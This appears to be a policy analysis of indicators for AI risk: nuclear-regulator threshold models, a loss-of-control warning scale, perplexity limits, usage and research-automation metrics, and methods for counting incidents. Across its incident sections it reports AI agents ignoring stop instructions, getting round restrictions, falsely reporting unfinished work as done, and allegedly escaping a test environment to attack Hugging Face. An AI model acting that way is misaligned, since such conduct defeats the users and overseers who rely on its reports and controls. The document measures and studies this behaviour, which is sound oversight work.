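The rule about self-discovered problems seems a good one for AI. Stein and colleagues worry that companies will detect less misuse if they have to report it, and the same concern applies to any indicator that leaves people worse off for looking for problems. The rule about several White results is a worse model. The NRC argues that it matches the response to the significance of White findings, and the NRC may be right, since it has 25 years of data and detailed accident models. For AI, nobody can yet calculate how much a single moderate problem matters, so several at once may be the best warning available.

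The industry would like to go further. Riti proposes dropping the indicator for scrams with complications, such as the loss of the normal water supply to the steam system. He argues that the main scram indicator already counts these events and that the definition confuses people: four of the eight questions about indicators that have reached the NRC since 2022 concerned this one. His complaint about the definition is fair, but fixing it would be better than dropping the indicator, because the main indicator counts a scram with complications the same as one without.

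### What a false alarm costs

An indicator will sometimes cross any threshold by chance. Suppose that a developer averages six incidents a month, that the incidents occur independently and that the underlying rate never changes. The number in a given month then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* incidents is e⁻⁶ × 6ᵏ ÷ *k*!. The probability of ten or more incidents is therefore about 8%.

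If a regulator set the threshold at ten, the chance of a false alarm would be about 8% in any one month, but about 65% (1 − 0.916¹²) over a year. In most years, then, the regulator would investigate a company where nothing had changed. With five independent indicators of this kind, at least one would give a false alarm in more than a third of all months.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes real changes easier to miss. With a threshold of 13 incidents, the probability of a false alarm falls to about 10% a year. But if the true rate doubled to 12 a month, that threshold would catch the change in its first month only about 42% of the time, compared with about 76% for a threshold of ten. The better choice depends on what happens after an alarm. A threshold of ten produces about one false alarm a year, which does little harm if the agreed step is a phone call and a request for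 the records. False alarms would be very disruptive if the step were to withdraw a product that millions of people use, and after the second one the officials in charge would probably start looking for reasons to ignore the third.

The NRC allows for chance results by making its first step mild. A White indicator leads to an inspection and a conversation, which do little damage if the plant was just unlucky. The NRC saves harsher steps for results that chance is unlikely to produce. Its 95% rule is also more lenient than it looks, because the NRC based it on each plant's worst value over the whole period of the data. A rule that kept 95% of plants Green in each quarter would flag many more of them over several years.

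Real incidents fit the Poisson model less closely because one faulty update can cause a dozen in a week, so clusters are more common than the model predicts. Use also grows, so incidents would eventually exceed a fixed limit of ten every month even if the product became safer. A limit on the rate per session would avoid this problem.

### Warning levels for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies "indications and warning", a method intelligence agencies use to detect threats before they arrive. The institute, an American think tank, defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its human operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. It uses "indicators" for behaviours that could in theory be a sign of loss of control, and "indications" for documented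 cases of those behaviours.

It proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The evidence for these behaviours determines which of five warning levels above normal operation applies.

| Level | What observers have found |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
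| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across products or uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Failure of the means of control, with harm on a large scale and few ways to contain it |

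The institute says that all seven indicators have already appeared across experiments, academic research and real deployments. By its own scale, this rules out levels 0 and 1 at publication. The scale can still give warning, but only if people can tell level 2 from level 3, and the definitions make that difficult. Suppose that agents at three companies gave themselves access to files they were not supposed to open. One analyst might call these isolated incidents and another a consistent pattern. It would help to know whether the three cases came from a thousand sessions or a billion, but the levels don't refer to exposure. It is also unclear whether level 4 requires everything in its description or any one part of it.

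The scale has readings and rough thresholds but, unlike the NRC's matrix, doesn't specify who must act at each level or how. The institute hopes that organisations will use the levels to agree on responses in advance, and it left concrete measures to later publications. Such measures would be fairly easy to write, but it would be harder to get competing companies to accept the same ones. For instance, a level 3 reading might require each developer's head of safety to restrict agents' access to outside systems until an outside reviewer had examined the incidents.

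Because the scale draws on evidence from laboratories, products and published research, it can pick up new kinds of problem that a single measure could easily miss. It would respond to one very serious case as well as to a rising count.

### Perplexity as a limit on development

A later proposal has the opposite strengths because it relies heavily on one precise number. In a post OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked frontier developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to build models beyond a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

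Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining. They then show the model text that they kept out of the training data, and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

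Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and lower values are better. If a model gave the two tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its log-perplexity would be (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04 and its perplexity about 2.8. This is the perplexity it would have if it had been choosing between about 2.8 equally likely tokens each time.

Pachocki gives a log-perplexity on OpenAI's internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. A recent model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model. He expects further major capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be.

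Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, then said that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the same text, about level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes his statement. The two scores can be compared directly because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data and both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

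Most companies could not make that comparison. If one tokenizer divides 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens and another divides it into 200, two models that predict the whole text equally well might have errors of 0.80 and 1.00 per token. That gap is almost as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that solved the mathematics problems. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte instead, which divides the total prediction error in bits by the length of the text in bytes and gives both models about 0.29. The companies would still need a common test text, and a model trained mostly on computer code would do better on OpenAI's text than one trained mostly on novels.

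The more serious objection is that perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which appeared almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI trained its models to reason step by step, which made them far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this problem, which is presumably one reason he wants other measurements as well.

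Mowshowitz lists further difficulties himself. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows where that floor is. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger jumps in ability, so equally spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger leaps. Mowshowitz doubts that a lower score caused the breakthrough in mathematics, since many things were improving at the same time. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Without such predictions, it is hard to justify any particular limit before models have crossed it.

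There are still good reasons to track the number. Benchmarks become less useful as models master them, whereas OpenAI has used perplexity for years. It also reflects more efficient training methods, which a limit on computing power would not account for. But it is an indicator of development, because it describes a base model before anyone uses it. It would be the same however many people the company later gave the model to. Pachocki called for a first limit but did not propose a value or name a body that would decide whether a company had crossed it.

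### When companies are judged by the measure

The problem that Susan Athey raised, which economists call Goodhart's law, is that a measure often loses its meaning once people aim for it. Aiming for a good score on the scram indicator could be dangerous. In 2000, some industry representatives warned that control-room staff might hesitate to shut down a reactor by hand, even when they should, because the shutdown would count against the plant.

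The NRC and the industry tested a replacement indicator for six months. During the test, the old and new indicators counted the same eight scrams at the participating plants. But when NRC staff reviewed all 92 scrams reported in 2000, they found 13 that the replacement would probably have missed, and they saw no sign that it would remove the temptation to delay a shutdown. The NRC kept the original. Its account gives no evidence that anyone had delayed a shutdown, but an AI indicator that counted how often staff stopped an agent mid-task would create the same temptation. It would be safer to count the events that made stopping necessary, whether or not anyone stopped the agent.

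The NRC had more success with emergency drills. A plant could have met the 90% target for correct decisions by sending the same well-rehearsed team to every drill. The NRC therefore added a second indicator, which turns White if fewer than 80% of key emergency staff have taken part. A drill counts towards participation only if its results also count towards the success rate. Utilities can still improve their score by holding extra drills. NRC staff considered preventing this but allowed it because they wanted plants to practise more. The best protection against gaming is probably to choose an indicator that is easiest to improve by doing what it is meant to encourage.

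Perplexity would be harder to protect, partly because a limit reverses the usual incentive. Companies normally want a good score, and the obvious way to cheat is to train the model on the test. A company close to the limit would want a worse score. It could submit an early version of the model, but an outside tester with a private text and access to the finished base model could prevent this. It could also choose a tokenizer with longer tokens, which are harder to predict, but measuring bits per byte would largely prevent that. However, a company could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and get the rest of its progress from later training, which would not be cheating and which no improvement to the perplexity test would detect.

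## Measuring how much AI is used, and for what

A regulator that wants to limit incidents per session has to know how many sessions there were. Any other rate also needs a measure of use, so someone has to decide which unit to count. At least five units are possible, and the choice can change which product appears most used and whether use appears to be growing.

### Users, conversations, tokens, computing power and hours

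A count of users shows how widely people have taken up AI, but someone who asks for one recipe a month counts the same as someone who runs coding agents all day. The count also depends on the period over which users are counted. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a figure of 400 million ChatGPT users by February 2025 without specifying whether they used it every week, every month or just once.

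Counting conversations shows how often people use a model, but conversations vary widely in size. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) examined conversations that produced a blog post or article. The median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat product and in Cowork, which handles longer tasks. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median session contained one human prompt. If people move from chatbots to agents, the number of prompts could fall while the models do more work.

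Tokens reflect the size of a task better than counts of users or conversations do. Anthropic found that, among work conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many. Suppose Anna asks for 20 explanations in a week and Ben builds one app. Each counts as one user, and Anna has 20 times as many conversations as Ben. But they use similar numbers of tokens, equal to about four median conversations for Anna and a little over three for Ben.

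Token counts don't measure how much a task matters. Conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although a mistake about a medicine could be much worse. A model that reasons longer before answering also uses more tokens for the same question.

Observers could instead count the computing power that companies use to run their models. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that an efficiency breakthrough can reduce the computing needed for the same activity, so the figure could fall while use rises. They also consider the figure highly sensitive, because it reveals a company's resources and productivity to competitors.

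Agent hours seem to suit systems that work for long stretches, but any definition of an agent hour has to specify whether time spent waiting counts. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026), agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, so a ten-hour session might contain two hours of work.

The best unit of usage probably depends on the harm. It is reasonable to measure bad medical advice per conversation, but unauthorised payments should be measured per agent session or per payment, and emotional dependence per person. Providers can calculate users, sessions and tokens from the same usage logs, so it would make sense to ask for all three.

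### What governments could request

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop listed data points that governments could request from companies. The table shows the seven that concern use. Hosts usually hold the first four, and application builders usually hold the rest. The last column gives the drawback that Stein and colleagues state for each.

| Data point | What it would help people do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
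| Number of users and total volume of requests | Measure how common AI is and how fast it is growing | The figure is coarse, and a survey may be enough |
| Use by sector | Spot critical industries that rely too much on AI or on one supplier | It may show competitors where the market has gaps |
| Use by location | Compare regional use with economic results | It may show gaps in regional markets |
| Minutes of downtime per month | Reduce the harm from outages as reliance grows | Competition already gives hosts a reason to avoid downtime |
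| Intended use of a request, such as therapy or CV screening | Decide which uses regulators should look at first | It may show which uses competitors have neglected |
| How much applications use tools, such as a web browser | Judge how far AI could act by itself | The choice of tools may be a trade secret |
| Anonymised chat logs, shared with consent | Study flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy suffers, and people who know they are sharing are a biased sample |

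Three of the seven drawbacks are really the same one, which is a stronger argument against publishing each company's figures than against collecting them. Publishing a combined total for several companies would reveal less about any one of them.

A survey could reasonably replace a count of users, but few people could say how many requests they sent last month. User counts can have legal consequences. Stein and colleagues mention the EU's Digital Services Act, which reserves its strictest rules for platforms with more than 45 million active users in the EU. A company just above such a threshold would have a reason to prefer a narrow definition of "active".

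The list dates from 2024 and has no measure of how long agents work or what they do without supervision, though its tool use indicator comes closest.

### The main series so far

Anthropic's Economic Index is the most detailed public series on what people do with a frontier model. Anthropic produces it mostly by having Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts. Anthropic (2026) introduced five groups of measures in January: the skills of the user and the model, the complexity of the task, how much autonomy Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal. Using Claude makes it cheap to classify huge numbers of conversations, but Claude is then rating its own success, so an outsider would want people to check a sample.

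Earlier editions each used a seven-day sample. Since the June edition, Anthropic has sampled some conversations every day. In the daily data, personal use made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays but almost 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample taken only that week would have greatly overstated how much people usually use Claude for tax advice.

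The June edition also sorts conversations by what they produce. Explanations were the most common result (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Anthropic also rates Claude's autonomy from one to five, and finds it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of this gap comes from people delegating more when they do the same kind of task in Claude Code. A company could therefore see autonomy rise because customers switched products, even if the way people used each product stayed the same.

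Anthropic assigns each conversation to the occupation whose workers normally do that task, which may not be the user's occupation. In a linked survey of about 9,700 Claude users, managers made up 23% of respondents but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, presumably because managers use Claude for many other tasks. The survey has its own bias. Women made up only 12% of the linked sample, and computing and mathematical workers made up about 30%, though they hold 4% of American jobs.

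OpenAI has published its own research on how people use ChatGPT. The two companies serve different customers, so neither can describe AI use in general from its own records.

Microsoft can observe a wider range of AI use because it makes the operating system on which many people open their chatbots. Misra and colleagues at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI in each of 147 economies, which they call AI User Share. They start with anonymised records of visits to 19 AI sites and apps, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's own Copilot, from Windows users who share diagnostic data. The measure would not count a person who uses GPT-4 only through Duolingo.

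The researchers leave out anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month. As Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains, the 90 minutes can include any activity that Microsoft tracks, so someone who meets the threshold may have used a chatbot only for a moment.

The rest of the method is extrapolation. Suppose that 30% of the tracked users in a country use AI, that the world average is 15%, and that people in this country share their data half as often as people elsewhere. The calculation then goes as follows:

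1. Because the sample is thin, the researchers give the national and world figures equal weight, which makes 22.5%.
2. They multiply by a factor for access to computers. If it is 0.6, the estimate for computers is 13.5% of the population.
3. They use general web traffic to estimate use on phones. If traffic is the same on phones and computers, that is another 13.5%.
4. They subtract the people who use both. They assume that the two habits are unrelated, so the overlap is 0.135 × 0.135, or 1.8%, and the final share is 25.2%.

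If everyone in this example who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the true share would be 13.5%, about half the estimate. Misra and colleagues accept that the real overlap is probably larger than they assume, but they expect only a slight overestimate. The factor for access to computers is also rough. It rises from 0.1 for the country with the fewest devices per person to 1 at the 90th percentile, as if everyone there had a computer.

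The trend is probably more reliable than the level if these errors stay much the same. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), AI User Share rose from 16.3% to 17.8% of the world's working-age population in the first quarter of 2026. The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. The series can also show sudden changes. After the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot in January 2025, the estimate for China rose from 8% to 20%, although Microsoft has limited data from parts of the country.

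A survey can reach people whatever product or device they use. The Collective Intelligence Project runs one called Global Pulse every two months in a range of countries. In *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*, Jackson describes questions about some of the riskier kinds of use, including whether people turn to AI for personal advice and whether agents act without human oversight. Another question is whether employers expect people to use AI at work, since company logs can't easily show whether a worker had a choice.

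Global Pulse also covers trust and expectations. When respondents ranked whom they trusted to act in their interest, chatbots came second, after family doctors and ahead of elected representatives. But respondents can only report the AI they notice. Jackson gives the example of social media feeds, which many people don't realise depend on machine learning. He doesn't give a sample size. If each round had 1,000 respondents, a change of less than about four percentage points between rounds could easily be chance.

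### Why the figures cannot be combined

Someone who uses Claude and ChatGPT on a Windows laptop may appear in the records of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and could also answer the Global Pulse survey. Adding the series together would count that person up to four times. The series also use different units, and adding a share of conversations to a share of the population or a share of survey answers gives a meaningless total.

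Country rankings also differ between sources. Anthropic ranks countries with an index that divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A country with 1% of those people and 2% of the use would score 2. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* (2026) reports that Australia ranked first of 121 countries in June with a score of 6.40, followed by Singapore. Microsoft puts the United Arab Emirates first. In the original table by Misra and colleagues, Singapore was also second, but Australia was 11th.

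Both rankings could be right. For example, 10% of adults in one country might use AI and have 100 conversations a month each, while 30% of adults in another have ten each. The second country would have three times the proportion of users, but the first would have more than three times as many conversations per adult (ten compared with three). Claude may also be more popular than its competitors in Australia. Because Anthropic's index is relative, it would not change if Claude use doubled in every country at once, whereas Microsoft's share should rise if more people start using AI.

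Official statistics aren't an easy alternative, since the US Census Bureau surveys businesses and has changed its question about AI. For now, readers can follow each series over time and give more weight to changes when several series move in the same direction. A real total would require providers to count the same thing and someone to estimate how many users they share.

### Fourteen measures of research automation

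None of these series separately shows how AI companies use their own models. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for what may be the most important internal use, developing better AI. The metrics cover everything from AI suggesting an idea to AI running the whole research process.

They want the metrics to cover the extent of automation, the pace of progress and the "oversight gap", their term for the difference between how much supervision the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap by producing more code than people can review, or by leaving staff with less first-hand knowledge of their systems. It could also narrow the gap, since AI can take over routine work and leaves detailed logs. The table groups the metrics by main use, though several have more than one, and gives the ratings by Chan and colleagues.

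| Main question | Metric, with its original number | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI do the research? | 1. Scores on tests of AI research tasks | High | Low |
| Could AI do the research? | 2. Experiments comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| How much does it do? | 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| How much does it do? | 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
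| How much does it do? | 8. How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| How much does it do? | 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How much does it do? | 12. Division of computing power between activities | Moderate to high | High |
| How much does it do? | 13. Computing as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
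| How much does it do? | 14. Actions that AI may take, and the approval each needs | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How fast is AI improving? | 5. Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Is oversight keeping up? | 3. Share of staged sabotage that oversight systems catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Is oversight keeping up? | 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
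| Is oversight keeping up? | 9. Defects in AI-produced work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Is oversight keeping up? | 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

Metrics 9 and 10, which would show oversight failing in practice, are among the hardest to collect and the most awkward to disclose. The easier ones tend to be ambiguous. Suppose a company spends $6 billion of its research budget on computing and $4 billion on everything else, so computing makes up 60%. If chip prices then rise by half, the share becomes 69% (9 ÷ 13), even though AI does no more of the work than before.

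Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. More AI involvement in major decisions would be worrying if defects in AI-produced work were rising too. A company that uses more computing power to run models internally might just be growing, but growth alone is a weaker explanation if internal use rises much faster than customers' use.

They advise companies to find out whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up other research, starting with tests and staff surveys. For the effect on oversight, they recommend decisions, researchers' time and permission lists as the most feasible places to start. Including decisions is a little odd, since they rate the feasibility of that measure as low to moderate because a company first has to agree which decisions count. Spending, computing power and headcount are simpler ways to track the extent of automation.

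They recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals. They suggest starting with high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, computing power and computing's share of spending. They recommend that third parties, such as non-profit research groups, estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources, and design surveys and time-tracking software that companies could adopt. An outsider without access can therefore estimate only a couple of the internal measures, and only roughly.

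Chan and colleagues also warn that many of the metrics lag behind events. AI might automate nearly all research tasks while progress still depends on people choosing the direction. Automating that last step could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. Since companies would collect most of the data themselves, they might also understate automation to avoid government intervention.

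### What companies publish instead

Anthropic publishes the figure closest to a measure of research automation. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic chose the rating scale, supplied the evidence, and used its own models to rate how much of each piece of work Claude had led.

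The share of code that AI writes is a more common statistic. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing. Chan and colleagues cite a statement by Google's parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google.

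We can't conclude from these numbers that Anthropic has automated nearly twice as much as Google. Alphabet's figure comes from its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, so it is most of a year older. "Contributions" and "new code" may also be different things. If an engineer accepts 80 lines from an AI and rewrites 30 of them, one company might credit the AI with 80 lines, another with 50, and a third with the whole contribution because the AI wrote most of it.

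Anthropic's two figures, dated within about a month of each other, show that Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributions but led only 26% of the research. Both can be true because a person may decide what to test and have Claude write the code. This suggests that code share is a poor proxy for research automation. Code share also has little room left to rise, so it could stay almost flat even if Claude took over choosing experiments.

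The filing contains other figures that resemble the proposed metrics. Anthropic disclosed that its internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, exceeded its monthly staff costs (excluding share-based pay) for the first time in April 2026. Chan and colleagues would instead use the actual cost of the computing, which probably differs from the list price. Anthropic's total headcount also grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Headcount would therefore have been a misleading measure of automation, although the total includes many people who are not researchers.

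Anthropic has also released some information on working time. According to Business Today, its agents began working more hours than its staff in March 2026, and by August the agents that employees directed themselves were working six times as many hours as those employees. If these hours include waiting time, six agent hours contain only about 1.2 hours of activity. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. This figure is the closest to what Chan and colleagues want to know about researchers' time, but it is a share of sessions rather than of the hours in a researcher's day.

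All of these figures are self-reported, and the direction of any bias may depend on the audience. Chan and colleagues worry that companies will play down automation in front of regulators. A company selling shares has the opposite incentive, and Rai quotes Anthropic telling investors that its internal use of Claude is "continuously accelerating our pace of development". A securities filing is still better evidence than a blog post, because misleading investors can have legal consequences, but a company can still give a flattering picture by choosing which accurate figures to disclose.

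### Which figures should be compulsory

The lack of shared definitions makes it hard to use these measurements in decisions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026 by the American research organisation RAND, suggests that planners should revise their longer timelines for advanced AI if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic would be about halfway to that threshold if "leads" means the same as "substantially automates", and far past it if writing the code is enough.

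RAND wants the leading companies to standardise how they monitor research automation, but it recognises that competition and the fear of regulation may stop any of them from going first. It therefore suggests that the companies act together through voluntary commitments or agreements that governments help to arrange. It leaves open what minimal set of indicators they should report.

A reasonable starting set would have four indicators: how computing power is divided between training, internal use and customers; the share of research that AI leads, measured on a common scale, with outsiders rating a sample; the list of actions that AI may take without approval; and the number of subversion incidents, alongside the internal agent hours in which they could have occurred. Companies could probably supply the computing figures first, since they already track computing power closely to control costs.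 The incident count would take longest, because companies would first have to agree on what counts as an attempt at subversion.

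## Counting incidents and harmful behaviour

In August 2026 a British monitoring project reported more than 300 cases from July in which users lost control of AI systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which keeps a public list of AI incidents, has a single entry for all of them, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. The project counts things that happened to users and the OECD counts events in the news, so both are correct by their own rules, but their totals can't be compared. A regulator who wanted to set a limit on incidents would first have to decide what counts as one incident.

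### What a definition has to settle

Anyone counting incidents has to decide whether to include events that caused no harm. If an agent tries to delete a customer database and a permission check stops it, the customer loses nothing, but the same agent would have done damage on a system without that check. The OECD puts actual harm under "incidents" and potential harm under "hazards", which seems right as long as reports give both totals. If one total covered both, a company that installed better permission checks would turn harms into near misses, but its figure would not improve.

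A count also needs a scale of severity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) places cases of lost control on two scales, one for how many people a case affects and how badly, and one for how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. The second is easy to forget. Deleting a database that has a good backup may be disastrous for only an hour, while medical records leaked online can keep spreading for years.

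Observers also have to consider whether the model caused the incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, has an entry about a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. A person misused that system, and it isn't a frontier model, so the case would only add noise to an indicator of how frontier models behave. In many other cases, the cause is harder to identify. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the model may have misread a clear instruction, the user may have given a vague one, or the application builder may have given the agent more access than it needed. Finding the cause can take months, so it would be more practical to count every case in which a frontier model took the harmful action, and to add the cause once it is known.

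Finally, several reports may describe the same incident. The AI Incident Database numbers incidents and reports separately and lists report 7977 under incident 1697. If neither sequence has gaps, the database has an average of nearly five reports per incident.

How to count incidents is less obvious when many agents take part in one event. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and software. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports an allegation that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. Counting 700 incidents would let one event dominate the year's figures. It seems better to count one incident and record the number of agents as a measure of its size.

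### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory, which reported the 300 cases, is probably the most ambitious attempt by outsiders to count harmful behaviour by AI systems. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British non-profit, runs it, and the UK government's AI Security Institute paid for the prototype. The Observatory works from conversations and screenshots that users post on X (formerly Twitter), so it doesn't need any AI company's cooperation.

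Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) explain the method in *Scheming in the wild* and give results for 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They looked for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and related behaviour that was misaligned or covert but not clearly both. The cases generally involve agents that ignored instructions to stop, got round restrictions, or told users they had finished work they had not done.

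| Stage | What happens | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Software collects posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| First filter | A cheap language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant and keeps doubtful ones | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 reads each post and its images and scores it from 0 to 9; posts with at least 5 stay, unless they describe an experiment | 895 posts |
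| Removing duplicates | Software and researchers group posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

According to the paper's summary, the researchers analysed over 183,420 transcripts. These had only passed a deliberately broad filter, and fewer than one in 200 scored 5 or more, so the total could give an inflated impression of the number of incidents.

Removing duplicates takes three steps. Software first groups posts whose summaries use similar language. It then merges groups about the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their wording is close enough. The researchers also checked that each of 14 viral incidents appeared only once. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that the method may miss some duplicates and merge some separate incidents. The second error could become more common over time if incidents become more frequent, because two strangers would be more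 likely to lose files to the same coding agent in the same month and describe it in similar words. Their reports may then be counted as one incident.

The count also depends heavily on the passing score. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, so raising the passing score to 6 would have left 182. One incident scored 8 and none scored 9. A score of 5 is hard to interpret because the scale mixes the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour. It can mean partial evidence of something serious or clear evidence of something minor. Claude also scored each post separately for harm, but that score didn't decide which posts counted as incidents. For an indicator, it would be better to require a fixed standard of evidence and report severity separately.

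Most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse, partly because today's agents mainly work with code and data, which often have backups. Exceptions included permanent loss of data and a 13-hour outage of computing infrastructure. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that misunderstood instructions might explain the more severe cases just as well as scheming. This uncertainty matters less for counting harmful behaviour than for a theory of scheming, because the user loses the data whichever explanation is correct.

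### How well the classifier works

The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. Two experts scored each post, and nine language models then scored all of them three times. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' combined score, with a kappa of 0.77.

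This is good evidence that Claude applies the scale much as the experts do, but weaker evidence that the 698 incidents are real. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include every kind of behaviour they were looking for, whereas nearly all of the 183,420 posts Claude scored were irrelevant. If Claude wrongly passed one in every 400 irrelevant posts, there would be about 460 false cases, roughly half of the 895. A test on 52 posts could easily miss an error that rare. Having people check a random sample of the 698 incidents would be a better test and would not take long.

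False cases may also get in because a user fakes a screenshot, exaggerates, or leaves out the instruction that explains what the model did. The prompt therefore tells Claude to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error if that is plausible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Nobody can vouch for every report there either, but regulators still find them useful.

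The growth in the count is harder to dismiss than its level. The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, or 4.9 times as many, while the number of posts that passed the first filter grew only by a factor of 1.7. Even if all 65 early incidents had been false, the same error rate per post would have produced only about 111 false incidents in the final period. Something else must have changed, such as how the models behaved, how much people used agents, or what kind of evidence users posted.

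### The figures for July

The later figures come from press reports. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports more than 300 cases in July, almost twice June's total. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) says the Observatory had recorded more than 1,600 cases so far that year, mostly from software developers, and that a growing proportion were more severe.

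The News International describes this as a "record pace", but the Observatory had already found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. If its method stayed the same, July was roughly as bad as that period. June would have had about 160 incidents, below the year's monthly average of 200 to 230 (depending on whether the 1,600 include August), so the doubling partly reflects an unusually quiet June. Readers would have seen this at once if they had been given the Observatory's figures for every month instead of a comparison between two.

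### From a count to a rate

Even a perfect monthly series would not show whether AI systems were becoming safer. The number of incidents that observers record depends on three things:

observed count = true rate × exposure × probability of being reported

The true rate is the number of incidents per session, and exposure here is the number of sessions. The formula assumes that every recorded incident is real, so any false ones would have to be subtracted from the count first.

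Suppose that recorded incidents double from 150 in one month to 300 in the next, while agent sessions rise from 100 million to 250 million (the session figures are invented). Recorded incidents per million sessions then fall from 1.5 to 1.2. If users are equally likely to report an incident in both months, the agents have become 20% safer per session, although they have harmed more people in total.

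If users reported 10% of incidents in the first month but only 5% in the second, the actual number of incidents rose from 1,500 to 6,000, and the actual rate rose from 15 to 24 per million.

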